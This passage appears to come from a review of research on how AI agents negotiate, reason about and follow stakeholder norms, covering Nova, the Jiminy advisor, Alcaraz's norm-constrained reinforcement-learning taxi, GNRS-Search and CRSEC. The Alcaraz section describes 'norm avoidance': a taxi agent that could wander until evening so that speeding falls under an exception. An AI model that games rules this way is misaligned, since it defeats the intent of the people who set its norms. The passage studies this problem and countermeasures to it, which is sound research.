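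Nova's agreements may have been no better than the baseline's. Three students in each group failed to reach any agreement with the baseline. If those failures count as 0, the baseline's successful negotiations averaged about 0.49 in the challenging task (0.28 × 7/4) and 0.50 in the concession task (0.33 × 9/6), about the same as Nova's. Nova's advantage would then be that it avoids deadlock. The negotiation records fit this explanation. In negotiations with the baseline, the two sides often swapped authorisations and prohibitions for 10 to 15 rounds and ended with a prohibition or no agreement.

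The printed instructions also tell both groups to negotiate with Nova first and the baseline second. The students didn't know which program was which, but a student who had just got a good deal from Nova might have held out for another from the baseline and run out of time. A simple remedy would have been to have half of the students negotiate with the baseline first.

Even a larger experiment of this kind would test only how well the program bargains. The students followed preferences the researchers gave them, and no norm applied to them afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real agency would keep to the deal.

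### From common goals to sanctions

Boella and van der Torre had earlier described norm negotiation as a longer process that begins with what the parties want to achieve together and ends with their reasons to comply. *Norm negotiation in online multi-player games* (Boella, Caire and van der Torre, 2008) uses the example of EverQuest players attacking the Sleeper, a supposedly unkillable monster. Three negotiators, a, b and c, go through four steps.

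First, they announce their goals and abilities. Each wants things done that it can't do itself:

| Negotiator | Wants | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| a | Show the Sleeper a picture; scare it to death | Hit its feet; throw stones; shoot |
| b | Hit its feet; scare it to death | Throw stones; shoot; show the picture |
| c | Hit its feet; throw stones | Shoot; show the picture; scare it to death |

Second, they agree on a common goal, which has to include something new for each of them. A norm already obliges a to hit the feet, so that doesn't count as new. The goal must therefore include throwing stones, for c, and scaring the Sleeper, which satisfies both a and b. In the example, a proposes these two actions, b rejects the proposal and suggests adding the picture, and everyone accepts because the protocol allows no further proposals.

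Third, they divide the work and choose sanctions. Negotiator a must throw stones, b must show the picture and c must scare the Sleeper. Anyone who fails to do their task might lose their place in the group, face a penalty or lose reputation.

Fourth, each negotiator accepts the norm publicly and states which of its goals the norm serves. Here, negotiator a accepts because b will show the picture, b accepts because c will scare the Sleeper, and c accepts because a will throw stones.

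In *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre present a fuller model with an exact test for the fourth step. An agent accepts a norm if the norm fulfils a desire that would otherwise go unfulfilled, and if every other agent's best choice is to comply as long as the rest do. The second condition explains why some norms need sanctions. Suppose a successful attack is worth 5 to each player, the effort of doing a task lowers a player's payoff by 2, and the attack can succeed with one player missing. A player who does nothing gets 5 instead of 3, so the others shouldn't expect compliance unless the sanction lowers the payoff by more than 2. Boella and van der Torre assume that a sanction follows every violation automatically.

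Nova covers mainly the middle of this process:

| Step | In Nova |
|---|---|
| State goals and abilities | No; values stay private and abilities play no part |
| Agree on a common goal | No |
| Agree on obligations | Yes, and on prohibitions and authorisations |
| Agree on sanctions | No, though each norm records who answers to whom |
| Accept the norm | Partly; a party accepts an offer without checking whether the other will comply |

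Leaving out the common goal makes sense for the hospital and the agency, which may not have one. The players, by contrast, all want to kill the Sleeper, so Boella and colleagues can assume that everybody benefits from an agreement. Nova can also handle permissions, the kind of norm the hospital and the agency settle on, whereas Boella and van der Torre leave negotiating them to future work.

The lack of sanctions is a more serious gap, and Aydoğan and colleagues mention them as a possible addition. If an officer looks up a neighbour's records without a national security case, the hospital can identify the violation and the violator, but the deal specifies no penalty.

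### Whom an agreement binds

Negotiated norms have an authority that a solver's output lacks, because the parties consented to them. The hospital can hold the agency to the deal because the agency accepted it. But this authority extends only to the parties, and only to matters that are theirs to decide. For example, an agreement between two people can't give one of them the right to read a third person's letters.

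The records belong to patients, third persons who take no part in the negotiation over who may read about their illnesses. Aydoğan and colleagues also give examples of norms for physicians, although the three stakeholders in their opening scenario are the hospital's administration, its legal department and the government agency. An employment contract may entitle the hospital to impose such norms on its physicians, but the authority then comes from the contract and not from the negotiation. For the patients, it would have to come from their consent or from a law.

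Because large groups need representatives, Boella and colleagues allow a subset of the players to negotiate for the rest. They also let a player announce a goal on everyone's behalf, and they treat silence as consent, so anyone who doesn't press a "Not me!" button counts as sharing the goal. This is convenient for planning an attack on a monster, but it would be an alarming way to create duties, because players who were away from the game would count as having agreed. The final step guards against this by requiring the players who want to take part to accept the norm themselves.

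### Vetoes and fallback positions

Both models require unanimity, since a single refusal blocks a norm. This protects minorities much better than an average of survey answers does. If homosexual couples were a party to the negotiation, no majority could impose an adoption ban on them. But unanimity becomes very hard to reach as the group grows. If each of 200 players independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only about 13 per cent of the time. A veto also protects existing rules, and a group that can't agree still needs a way to decide whose norms take priority.

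Equal vetoes don't give the parties equal bargaining power, because some of them lose more than others by refusing a deal. Suppose full access to the records is worth 10 to the agency and the deal in the fourth offer is worth 6. If the agency gets nothing without a deal, it should accept. If it could get most of the records through the courts, an outcome worth 8, it should refuse and demand more. The hospital would then have to offer better terms even though neither side's values had changed.

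*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* has an example in which the party with less to lose does less of the work. Two agents can rearrange some blocks together, in a plan with one role that costs 6 and another that costs 2. Reaching the goal is worth 3 to the first agent and 6 to the second. They can draw lots for the roles, with odds that leave both with the same expected gain of ½. The first agent then gets the easy role with a probability of 7/8, and its expected cost is

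7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 6 = 2.5,

while the second agent's is 5.5. This rewards pretending not to care. If the second agent claimed that the goal was worth only 5.2 to it, the same rule would lower its expected cost to 5.1 and raise its real gain from 0.5 to 0.9. If it claimed less than 5, there would be no deal at all.

Boella and van der Torre (2004), in *Negotiating the distribution of obligations with sanctions among autonomous agents*, show that being the only agent able to carry out part of an obligation can also increase or reduce that agent's bargaining power. For instance, only agent c can scare the Sleeper to death, so it can threaten to withhold its help, but it can't pass the job to anyone else.

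Agents could apply a stricter test than self-interest. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI agents might judge proposed agreements by whether they are justifiable to each party and to the institutions that enforce them. A deal that the hospital accepted only because it couldn't afford a court case might fail this test. The negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as a justification. The paper also lists as an open question how to detect agents that falsely claim to be principled.

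### People who arrive later

An agreement may also outlast the group that made it. In *SCARCE* (2026), language-model agents that write software bid for time on a shared computing cluster. They propose rules during their negotiations and later cite those rules instead of negotiating again. But an agent that joined after the negotiation would have to follow a rule it had never accepted, and the others' earlier agreement would not justify the rule to it.

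Aydoğan and colleagues expect agents to negotiate again when circumstances change, and Boella and van der Torre say that the parties can repeat the steps of their process. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, argue that the fit between a group's values and its norms can't be permanent, since members join and leave and values change. They propose to maintain it by refining the norms and by influencing the members' values. Refining the norms renews consent if the members take part, but influencing their values could undermine it. An operator could avoid changing an unpopular norm by persuading people to like it.

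Renegotiation gives newcomers limited help if the old norm stays in force until everyone accepts a new one, because members who benefit from the old norm can refuse to change it. An expiry date would remove this advantage but give a similar one to anyone who preferred to have no norm. Patients could have a representative in the next round of talks between the hospital and the agency, but by then officers may already have read the patients' records.

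Joining can itself count as consent if people know the rules and have a reasonable alternative. A player who dislikes the rules of a raiding group can find another group, but a patient who arrives at the hospital by ambulance has no such choice.

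## The Jiminy advisor: deciding between stakeholders' conflicting norms

A smart speaker that overhears a possible crime has to respond before its manufacturer, its owners and the authorities can negotiate a norm. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes storing each stakeholder's norms in the machine in advance and computing which to follow when they conflict. The paper names the program after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience, and calls each stakeholder's stored set of norms an *avatar*.

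The avatars contain norms instead of a ranking of values, so the advisor doesn't have to derive obligations from values. Each stakeholder has already done that, using whatever moral theory it prefers. The advisor can therefore use a law, a company policy and a family's house rules in the same calculation. The difficulty is choosing between them when they conflict. Liao and colleagues reject both majority voting and a fixed order in which, for example, the law always overrides the user.

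### Arguments, attacks and accepted sets

The advisor uses formal argumentation, a set of logical methods for reasoning with conflicting claims. An *argument* is a conclusion together with the facts and rules that support it. It *attacks* another argument if its conclusion contradicts the other's conclusion or a step leading to it. Suppose a family is planning its Sunday:

- A: The radio forecasts sunshine, so we should have a picnic.
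- B: The newspaper forecasts rain, so we should stay at home.
- C: That newspaper is a week old, so it has no forecast for this Sunday.

A and B attack each other, and C attacks B. In an *accepted set*, no argument attacks another, and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks one of its members. The advisor looks for accepted sets that are as large as possible. Here the only one is {A, C}. Without C there would be two, {A} and {B}, and the family would have to choose. For the advisor, a *moral dilemma* exists when the accepted sets contain conflicting obligations.

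Arguments about facts outrank arguments about obligations, because a duty to do something is no evidence that anyone has done it. Arguments about permissions also outrank those about obligations, because permissions are exceptions to obligations.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) illustrates an early version of the advisor with a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The law's argument is that the house should alert the police. The parents argue that it should alert them instead, and the manufacturer argues against reporting customers unless the law requires it. The teenager's argument, that medical use would not be illegal, fails because a sensor indicates recreational use. This leaves two accepted sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against.

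The 2019 version chose between such sets by ranking values, with legality first in the example. The result also depended on the rule for comparing sets of values. Under one rule, the house calls the police, and under another, the two sets tie. If autonomy had ranked first, the first rule would have left the matter to the parents. Liao and colleagues suggested that users could rank the values for non-critical devices, and that certification authorities might eventually supply rankings. The 2023 version drops the ranking of values and, as a last resort, ranks the stakeholders instead.

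### A speaker that overhears a threat

In the main example of the 2023 paper, a smart speaker that collects user data finds information about a danger that could cost many lives. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The avatars contain six norms:

| Stakeholder | Norm |
|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer's devices must comply with the law |
| Law | A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation |
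| Household | A device that collects user data must protect its users' privacy |
| Household | A device with information about a grave danger to society must report it to the authorities |
| Manufacturer | A device that detects such a danger must collect user data without asking permission |
| Manufacturer | Being registered in Norway counts as doing business there |

The advisor also needs a list of which conclusions conflict, and all the stakeholders share the same list. In the example, protecting privacy and complying with the law attack each other. Collecting data without permission and protecting privacy also attack each other, as do collecting data without permission and complying with the GDPR. Two other attacks go only one way, from protecting privacy to reporting the danger and from collecting data to complying with the law.

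The advisor first checks whether the stakeholders agree when it considers each of them separately. If they don't, it has three ways of resolving the dilemma, which it tries in order:

| Stage | Obligations that survive |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder separately | Law: comply with the law. Household: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data |
| Comparing all the arguments | *Either* collect data and report the danger *or* protect privacy |
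| Combining the norms | *Either* comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger, *or* collect data and report the danger, *or* protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
| Applying precedence rules | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger |

When each stakeholder is considered separately, the household faces a dilemma between privacy and reporting. Privacy prevails because it attacks reporting and reporting does not attack it. The three stakeholders then make three recommendations, each of which conflicts with the other two.

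The advisor combines all the arguments and looks for accepted sets again. Complying with the law no longer appears in any accepted set, because collecting data attacks it, and privacy, the only argument that could attack collecting data in return, also conflicts with complying with the law. Reporting the danger reappears, because collecting data defends it by attacking privacy.

The advisor can now combine norms from several stakeholders into one argument. The manufacturer's avatar states that a company registered in Norway does business there, and the law's avatar states that a company doing business there must comply with the GDPR. Together they produce a duty to comply with the GDPR, which neither produces alone. This duty attacks collecting data and so reinstates complying with the law. The result is three accepted sets instead of two, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that combining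 the norms worsened the disagreement. In a variant, the law's avatar instead permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect privacy. That permission resolves the dilemma at this stage, and the speaker must comply with the law and report the danger.

**Applying precedence rules.** Finally, the advisor applies rules about whose norms prevail in which circumstances. The example has three:

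- If the device collects data, the law prevails over the manufacturer.
- If there is a grave danger, the law prevails over the household.
- If there is no grave danger, the household prevails over the law.

When a weaker stakeholder's argument attacks a stronger stakeholder's, precedence cancels the attack, or reverses it if it went only one way. Complying with the law therefore defeats both protecting privacy and collecting data. With privacy defeated, nothing attacks the duty to report the danger, so the speaker reports it.

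The speaker passes on information about its owners because the law outranks the household. But the duty to report is one of the household's norms, even though the household's avatar put privacy first. The law's avatar contains no such duty.

An application need not go through every stage. Liao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car could use the best recommendation it has when its time runs out. In sensitive applications, the stakeholders might agree to stop at the first stage that resolves the dilemma, so that the precedence rules favour someone only when necessary.

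### How much depends on the inputs

The speaker's recommendation is easy to overturn. Applying the paper's definitions to altered versions of the example gives these results, of which only the first is in the paper:

| Change to the example | What the speaker must do |
|---|---|
| None | Comply with the law and the GDPR, report the danger |
| In a grave danger, the household prevails over the law | Comply with the GDPR, protect privacy |
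| Protecting privacy and complying with the law do not conflict | Comply with the law and the GDPR, protect privacy |
| The household has no avatar | Comply with the law and the GDPR |
| The manufacturer adds a permission not to report dangers | Comply with the law and the GDPR |

Each of the four changes removes the duty to report a danger to many lives. The first is a direct choice about precedence, but the others are less obvious. For example, the speaker stays silent about the danger if someone deletes the conflict between protecting privacy and complying with the law from the shared list. That conflict is hard to justify, since the GDPR is itself a law that protects privacy.

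The last change shows a weakness in how the advisor treats permissions. The definitions rank a permission above an obligation whichever stakeholder wrote it, and the precedence rules only affect arguments of the same kind. A manufacturer could therefore cancel a household's norm by adding a permission, even if a precedence rule put the household first. Liao and colleagues mention the legal idea that a lower authority may not prohibit what a higher one permits, but they rank arguments without considering which stakeholder has higher authority. They make every avatar's norms public, so the other stakeholders could at least notice the new permission and object.

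### Who writes the precedence rules?

Anyone can read the precedence rules, which gives them a clear advantage over a hidden compromise. The advisor can also explain its recommendation by tracing the attacks. If an owner asks why the speaker did not protect their privacy, the advisor can answer that complying with the law defeated privacy because a precedence rule favours the law when there is a grave danger. It cannot justify the rule itself, because it contains no reason for it.

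Liao and colleagues take the precedence rules as given and say that their source depends on the application. The manufacturer is likely to write the rules, since it builds the device, and it is also one of the stakeholders the rules rank. The rules in the example do not favour the manufacturer, but the method does not prevent it from writing rules that do.

The method does prevent a subtler kind of self-promotion. Suppose a precedence rule favours the police in life-threatening situations. The police could try to gain precedence by classifying a loud argument as life-threatening. The advisor applies the rule only if that classification survives the other stakeholders' objections before anyone has precedence. If the rule applied first, the police could use their precedence to defend the classification that gave it to them.

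Liao and colleagues compare the advisor to the law on cross-border cases, such as an inheritance involving several countries. No country ranks above the others, but each has rules about which country's law to apply. A court gets its authority from its own state, but a smart speaker has no such backing unless a legislature prescribes the precedence rules or the owners accept them when they buy the device. Owners can't accept the rules on behalf of their guests, whose voices the speaker also records.

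Guests have no avatar, and the advisor treats a missing stakeholder as one without objections. If the avatars present all recommend the same action, the advisor finds no dilemma, however strongly a guest would disagree. A missing stakeholder can also affect outsiders. The row without a household avatar lacks both the household's claim to privacy and the only norm that would have led to a warning for the people in danger.

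The paper calls the result a moral agreement, but this only means that the recommended obligations don't conflict. Unlike a party to a negotiation, a stakeholder who rejects the precedence rules can't block the outcome. The paper mentions an off switch that would let users disengage the advisor, but an owner who used it because of one precedence rule would lose the protection of every other norm too. A better remedy might be a right to challenge the rule before a court or regulator, with the rule staying in force until they decide.

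Sometimes a dilemma remains even after the advisor applies the precedence rules. Liao and colleagues suggest that the advisor then either leave the machine free to choose or pass on obligations from as many of the accepted sets as possible without creating a dilemma. The first option gives the machine the most freedom when the stakeholders' disagreement is hardest to resolve. A designer could add a default, such as asking a person or doing nothing, but would need to justify that to the stakeholders too.

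The advisor can also act as a *governor* that blocks any action it does not recommend, a form of regimentation. It can instead advise a machine that has its own ethical reasoning, either by taking over certain decisions or by treating the machine's reasoning as another stakeholder.

### Attaching the advisor to a learning agent

The Jiminy advisor selects actions in advance, which is difficult when their consequences are uncertain. Alcaraz's thesis, presented in March 2026, instead describes a method that evaluates an agent's actions afterwards. The agent can then learn from them through *reinforcement learning*, which is learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. Van der Torre, one of the advisor's inventors, supervised the thesis.

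The agent's designers provide the norms, and the avatars supply arguments about when those norms apply. For example, one norm prohibits an autonomous taxi from stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar claims an exception for taxis but withdraws it for taxis not in service. The law's avatar removes the exception on high-speed roads and when a parking space is nearby. After each action, a program called the *judge* works out which arguments the new situation supports. If the norm still applies and the taxi has broken it, the judge sends the taxi a violation signal of −1.

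The taxi learns separate estimates of the reward and the violations to expect from each action, including its later consequences. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose a customer is waiting beside a city road with a speed limit of 50 km/h and a parking space nearby. Alcaraz gives these illustrative estimates:

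| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h to pick up the customer at the parking space. If each violation only subtracted 30 points from its reward, stopping on the road would still yield 70 points, and the taxi would stop there. Alcaraz keeps the two estimates separate because a large enough reward could outweigh any fixed penalty.

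The norms therefore restrict which actions the agent will cho, and leave its reward for the task unchanged. The agent can still violate them. It may misjudge an action if it has not learned enough, and if every available action breaks a norm, it takes one with the fewest expected violations. In the basic version all norms count equally, so driving on the pavement counts as no worse than exceeding the speed limit. A designer can rank or weight the norms to change this.

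An agent following the strict rule may also give up a lot of reward to avoid a very small risk. Alcaraz therefore adds an optional tolerance. In one example, an action with no expected violations has a reward of 10 and an action with 0.2 expected violations has a reward of 15. The strict agent chooses the first, while an agent with a tolerance of 0.3 chooses the second. Somebody has to set this tolerance, and it applies to each decision separately, so a limit as low as 0.3 could allow up to three expected violations over ten decisions.

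### Tests on a small grid

Alcaraz tests the strict and tolerant agents in a simulated town of 10 by 10 cells, recording their rewards and violations during training. The taxi must collect a passenger and deliver them to a building within 60 steps. It gets 100 points for the delivery, but loses 1 point for each slow move and half a point for each fast one. The norms prohibit speeding, driving on the pavement and stopping on the road. The taxi can collect the passenger on the road or use a parking space, which loses it 5 points. In the first version, the highest possible score without a violation is 79.

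A second version gives the taxi 50 points for collecting a passenger and deducts points for time only while the passenger is on board. The norm against speeding does not apply when a passenger is late, except in areas where the law's avatar rules out exceptions. The program assumes a passenger is late whenever the taxi carries one in the evening. The scoring could therefore encourage the taxi to wander until evening without losing points, then collect its passenger and drive fast without a violation. Alcaraz gives the best possible score in this version as 140.5, which is consistent with such a strategy because only fast moves with a passenger on board can produce the half point.

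Alcaraz calls the gaming of norms *norm avoidance*, and the wandering taxi appears to be an example. Alcaraz doubts that writing exceptions more carefully would be enough to prevent it, since designers have overlooked conceptual flaws many times in the history of computing. The thesis compares several countermeasures in small artificial environments, including some where the agent can bring about the exception to a norm.

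A third version of the taxi test deals with human control. The simulation enforces the speed limit with a 10 per cent probability even though an exception would normally apply. This prepares the taxi for an operator who can switch norms on or off after training. Alcaraz recognises that an attacker could misuse the switches, and suggests protecting the most sensitive norms from change. The operator's instructions take priority over the avatars, so the operator has more authority than any stakeholder.

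### Learning exceptions from behaviour

Writing every exception by hand would be laborious, so the thesis includes an algorithm called ARIA that learns exceptions from data about behaviour. The norm itself has to be known beforehand, and users can identify it with an existing method. ARIA then looks for circumstances where the norm does not apply and represents them as arguments that attack it. Alcaraz measures its accuracy on standard classification datasets and examines how well its graphs explain individual decisions.

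An exception can predict behaviour accurately without being justified. If most taxi drivers in the data parked on the pavement when it rained, the algorithm could learn rain as an exception to the norm against driving there. Pedestrians might never have agreed to that exception. Someone with authority over the pavement would need to approve it before it became part of an avatar.

The thesis also simplifies precedence. If two arguments attack each other and leave a norm's status undecided, the judge uses a fixed ranking of the stakeholders, whereas the Jiminy advisor makes precedence depend on the circumstances. If the ranking doesn't settle the matter either, the norm does not apply, so unresolved disagreements favour the agent's freedom to act.

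Once trained, the agent no longer needs its avatars, and Alcaraz proposes removing them to protect the stakeholders' private information. Investigators could reconnect them after an accident, but should need a warrant to do so, as the police do to search a house. A company might then be more willing to reveal its real rules to the program, but a customer left waiting by the road could not find out whose argument had kept the taxi from stopping.

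## Rules written by language models for simulated societies

The designers of Alcaraz's taxi write each norm themselves, and the program works out when it applies. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes GNRS-Search, a program that writes the norm too. It uses a language model to help turn a management goal into a workplace rule in ordinary prose.

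Language models write rules fluently, but the rules may be unenforceable. When Kong and colleagues simply asked a model for a rule about restaurant shifts, the rule relied on timestamps from a "designated attendance system" that the simulated restaurant did not have. GNRS-Search therefore settles a rule's content before its wording, and favours actions and records that exist in the simulation.

### A rule in five parts

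The program receives a goal, the roles, places, objects and actions involved, and a list of available records. The simulation has 12 kinds of action, such as checking in, trading and patrolling, and 11 kinds of evidence, such as movement logs and patrol reports. The program uses these to fill five slots. In the paper's worked example, the goal is to coordinate shared restaurant shifts so that a manager can verify when people arrive and finish. It leads to this rule:

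| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Waiters, cooks and the duty manager in the restaurant |
| Trigger | Somebody arrives for a shift or finishes one |
| Norm | They must check in within a 15-minute arrival window and check out at the end |
| Evidence | The movement log, the check-in log and the check-out log |
| Procedure | A manager reviews the case, and there is a way to get it corrected |

Suppose the movement log shows a waiter entering at 5 pm, but the check-in log has no entry until 5.25. Together, the logs establish a violation. A manager then reviews the case, and the waiter can ask for a correction, for example if the terminal was broken.

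A ranking of values does not cover exceptions, enforcement or appeals. The airport program could require everyone to show a passport without specifying who checks it or what a wrongly rejected traveller can do. The new format has a field for each of the three, so people can at least see when one is missing.

A field can be filled in and still give little detail. In the paper's example, the entire procedure is "manager review and correction path", which does not specify what the manager may do to a late waiter or who hears complaints about the manager. The rule also covers the duty manager, who might end up reviewing their own late arrival.

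### How the search works

For each goal, the program collects about 50 candidate pieces of a rule. Roughly a third come from a language model, and the rest from templates, the lists of roles and actions, and the simulation's records. If a piece from the language model mentions something the simulation doesn't contain, the program discards it.

It then assembles a complete rule and tries 200 changes to it. A change can replace the content of one slot, alter a number, swap the evidence, or adjust the trigger and the evidence together. It scores each version on features such as how well the version matches the goal and how well the records support it, and penalizes versions that fail a feasibility check.

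The program always accepts a change that raises the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score by d with probability

e^(−d/0.08),

which is 37 per cent for a drop of 0.08 and 5 per cent for a drop of 0.24. Accepting some bad changes helps the search escape from a rule that no single change can improve. Finally, a language model rewrites the result as polished prose, and the program rejects any rewrite that drops an essential part.

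### Results on 88 goals

Kong and colleagues ran each method three times on 88 goals. GPT-5.1, which was not told which method had produced each rule, graded the rules for specificity, executability, fluency, readability and faithfulness to the goal. A separate feasibility check, HARD-OK, gives each element of a rule a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the simulation's data directly support it. A rule fails if its average weight is below 0.5. The average grade makes up 80 per cent of the overall score, and the pass rate makes up the other 20 per cent.

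| Method | Fluency | Average grade | HARD-OK pass rate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 83.1 | 68.8 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Request for the five slots | 54.1 | 59.3 | 4.2 | 48.3 |
| Model criticises and revises its own draft | 50.2 | 58.6 | 3.8 | 47.6 |
| Imitation of CRSEC, an earlier system | 63.9 | 63.2 | 2.7 | 51.1 |
| GNRS-Search without the search | 64.5 | 63.7 | 46.2 | 60.2 |
| GNRS-Search without the model's candidates | 74.4 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 69.2 |
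| GNRS-Search | 92.5 | 81.0 | 51.1 | 75.0 |

GNRS-Search has the highest grade, but almost half of its rules, including the restaurant rule, fail the feasibility check. The data directly support four of the restaurant rule's 17 elements, partly support seven and don't support six, which gives an average of about 0.48. Without the language model's candidates, more rules pass, but they read like filled-in forms. That version would rank first overall if HARD-OK counted for 40 per cent instead of 20.

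The check is a rough guide, and human annotators were more lenient. In a sample of 48 tasks, three annotators judged 75 per cent of GNRS-Search's rules executable, compared with 81 per cent for the version without the model's candidates, but they still preferred GNRS-Search's rules overall.

Better phrasing may account for much of GNRS-Search's lead, although Kong and colleagues attribute its higher grades to structure rather than phrasing. GNRS-Search beats the version without the search by 28 points on fluency, and choosing a better trigger or log would not obviously improve the grammar. With randomly selected candidates, it still averaged 79.9, while an exact solver averaged only 64.8, even though the solver should be at least as good at finding high-scoring structures. In another experiment, which apparently skipped the final rewriting, the rules averaged about 50.

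That experiment also replaced the candidates for one slot at a time with candidates from unrelated goals. Replacing the norm candidates lowered the score by 4.7 points, while replacing the evidence candidates lowered it by only 1.2. Kong and colleagues conclude that evidence is the more robust part of a rule. The smaller drop could also mean that the grader gives little weight to evidence, even though evidence would matter to a waiter facing a penalty.

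The program did even better on 53 tasks based on real policies, including those of Wikimedia, GitLab and the Python community. All of its rules passed the feasibility check, and it scored 94.7 overall, compared with 86.1 for a model that revised its own draft. However, each task included a summary of the norm and, where applicable, the required and forbidden actions, the evidence and the procedure. The test therefore measures how well a program writes up decisions a community has already made.

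### CRSEC and its norm entrepreneurs

*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui et al., 2024) presents CRSEC as the first attempt to give societies of language-model agents their own norms. Its four modules are Creation and Representation, Spreading, Evaluation, and Compliance. A few agents, called norm entrepreneurs, create personal norms from descriptions of their characters and promote these norms in conversation. Other agents pick up norms from what they hear and see, check them for duplicates and conflicts, and plan their day with the accepted norms in mind.

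Ren and colleagues tested this with ten agents, three of them entrepreneurs, who spent two simulated days around a café. In all five runs, every agent adopted and followed the norms "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public". In one case, a smoker put out his cigarette when another agent complained, but he smoked again 12 minutes later and an entrepreneur reprimanded him a second time. The next day he reminded others not to smoke.

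The experiment also shows that a norm's success depends heavily on who promotes it. Five agents favoured tipping and five opposed it, but two of the three entrepreneurs favoured it, and tipping became the norm in every run. By choosing the entrepreneurs, the designers strongly influenced which norm won.

CRSEC has no threshold for which norms should bind everyone. Agents score each norm's importance from 1 to 100, but human evaluators noticed that most scores were between 80 and 100. Agents enforce the norms only by talking to one another, and Ren and colleagues leave sanctions to future work.

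The CRSEC imitation in the results table covers only the first of the four modules. It consists of a single prompt for a model to act as a norm entrepreneur and write one rule in the five-slot format. No agent spreads the rule or decides whether to follow it, so the low score doesn't show how well CRSEC itself works.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, argue that a setting as rich as the café experiment's makes it hard to isolate what produces the norms. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, add that building norms into the agents' architecture limits what researchers can conclude about norms emerging on their own.

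Muralidharan and colleagues also point out that agents can behave alike by imitating each other, without sharing a norm. In their experiment, 12 agents repeatedly decided how much of an endowment of 10 to contribute to a group fund. After each round, the agents privately reported what they thought was typical and what they thought was acceptable. Asking these questions raised average contributions by between 0.58 and 1.39, depending on the model, because the answers became part of the information for the next decision. Agents also came to agree more closely about what others do than about what anyone ought to do, so a designer who observed only the contributions might mistake common behaviour for a shared norm.

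### Who wanted the rule?

GNRS-Search starts with a goal from management and takes no input about what the staff want. Its search score includes a feature called "value consistency", but neither the goals nor the prompts list anyone's values. The program would receive the same input whether a restaurant's waiters ranked punctuality first or didn't care about it.

The inputs also determine whether there should be a duty, because each task lists required and forbidden actions in advance. One emergency rule, for instance, has to require patrols and forbid trade. A rule can be an obligation, a prohibition or both, but not a permission, and the program can't conclude that no rule is needed. The instructions for the final rewriting forbid softening "required" to "encouraged". As with clearing litter, a kindness such as helping a colleague carry plates would become compulsory if a manager listed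 it as a required action.

Some thresholds enter during the search without justification. The restaurant goal, as the paper summarises it, contains no number, yet the rule has a 15-minute window. The score rewards a concrete, checkable limit but does not measure whether a 16-minute delay harms anyone.

One remedy would be to give each group of stakeholders a language-model agent that argues or votes on its behalf. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a framework for personalised recommendations. In its tourism example, separate agents represent travellers, businesses such as hotels, and third parties such as residents worried about overcrowding. Each agent ranks the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

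Forster and colleagues object that existing systems of this kind assume people can state their values clearly as fixed policies. Finding out what people value, checking it with them and revising it has received much less attention, and developers may not share the values of the people affected. For example, waiters might all say they value punctuality, but realize after a week under a punctuality rule that they had meant not leaving colleagues alone during the dinner rush. A prompt based on their original answer would represent them badly.

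This objection partly applies to the framework in *Fair Agents*. The paper proposes identifying the values of businesses and third parties in advance, through research, surveys, interviews or joint design sessions, and writing those values into the agents' instructions. The plan includes asking real stakeholders what they think of the results, but so far only the design has been published.

The choice of voting rule matters too. Suppose five members of staff rank three options for late arrivals:

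| Number of staff | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15-minute limit | 30-minute limit | No limit |
| 2 | 30-minute limit | No limit | 15-minute limit |

The 15-minute limit beats each alternative by three votes to two. Under the Borda rule, which gives 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second, the 30-minute limit wins with 7 points to 6. *Fair Agents* lists Borda among several possible rules and leaves the choice to whoever sets up the system.

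### Agents that vote on their own laws

In several experiments, language models make laws for simulated societies, but the people or agents under those laws often have little part in making them. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a language model runs the legislature and changes the law in response to agents' lawsuits. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents propose and vote on legal rules to earn points, but no program carries out the winning rules. Gupta and colleagues' system comes closer to self-government. Its agents share a renewable resource, vote on a norm for using it, and can pay to punish anyone they think has broken the norm.

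In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery for 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round. After every harvest, they can propose laws written as computer code. These laws can cap catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or expel an agent. A program tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery and shows the voters a summary with a preview of the effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and runs again in every later round.

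This arrangement has a clear threshold, three votes out of five, and the code enforces the result. The agents also have authority over the fishery, because the experimenter gave it to them. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, five times each, and measured how often a community completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving:

| Fish stocks | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
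| Just enough for five on average | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Eventually enough for only four | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance is promising but uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21). Laws barely helped when fish were scarce. The measure also counts a community as successful if it expelled some members, provided nobody starved.

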